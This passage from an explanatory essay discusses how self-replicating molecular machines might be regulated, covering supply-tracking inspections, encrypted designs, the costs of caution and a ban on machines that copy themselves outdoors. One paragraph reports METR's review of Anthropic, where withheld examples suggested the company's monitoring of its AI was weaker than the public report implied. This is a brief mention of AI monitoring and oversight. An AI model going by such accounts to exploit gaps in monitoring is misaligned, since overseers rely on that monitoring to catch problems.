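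Artificial vitamins could make inspection easier. If every legal replicator needed a compound that only a few chemical plants produced, inspectors could compare the amount delivered with the number of registered machines, much as they account for nuclear material. A group that designed a replicator that didn't need the vitamin would escape this check, so inspectors would also need to search for unregistered factories. Jacobstein expects better sensors to help, at least when inspectors have more advanced technology than the people they inspect.

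Encrypting the designs of self-copying machines would protect them from thieves, but it would also prevent outside engineers from finding mistakes. Inspectors could receive the keys in confidence, though companies and governments might not trust the inspectors. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed disagreed about how plausible a secret national project to develop the technology would be.

METR's review of Anthropic shows how much a reviewer's conclusions depend on access. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Seeing the internal report still affected their judgement, because examples missing from the public version suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. An inspector of molecular factories would need to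 see the machines and their records, as well as the owner's account.

Caution also has drawbacks. Jacobstein argues that because rich countries suffer least from poverty, disease and natural disasters, they should not lightly give up a technology that might relieve these problems. He also fears that very strict rules would drive research underground. Umbrello and Baum are less sure how much people would gain from extra material wealth, because an additional dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. They expect the gains to depend heavily on how governments manage the technology and who gets access to it.

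A ban on machines that can feed and copy themselves outdoors would give up very little of the benefit of molecular manufacturing, because factories could make nearly all the same products. Even though nobody knows whether such machines are possible, this ban is much easier to justify than a moratorium on all molecular manufacturing, which would give up every benefit the technology might bring.

Early rules might be badly designed, because regulators do not yet know how the machines would work. But Umbrello and Baum note that a technology becomes harder to control once companies, institutions and careers depend on it. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who wrote about self-reproducing machines in the 1970s, thought the Foresight guidelines might be slightly too cautious. He said people could relax them later, as the NIH had done with its own guidelines. Tightening a loose rule would be much harder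 once a machine was spreading without human help.
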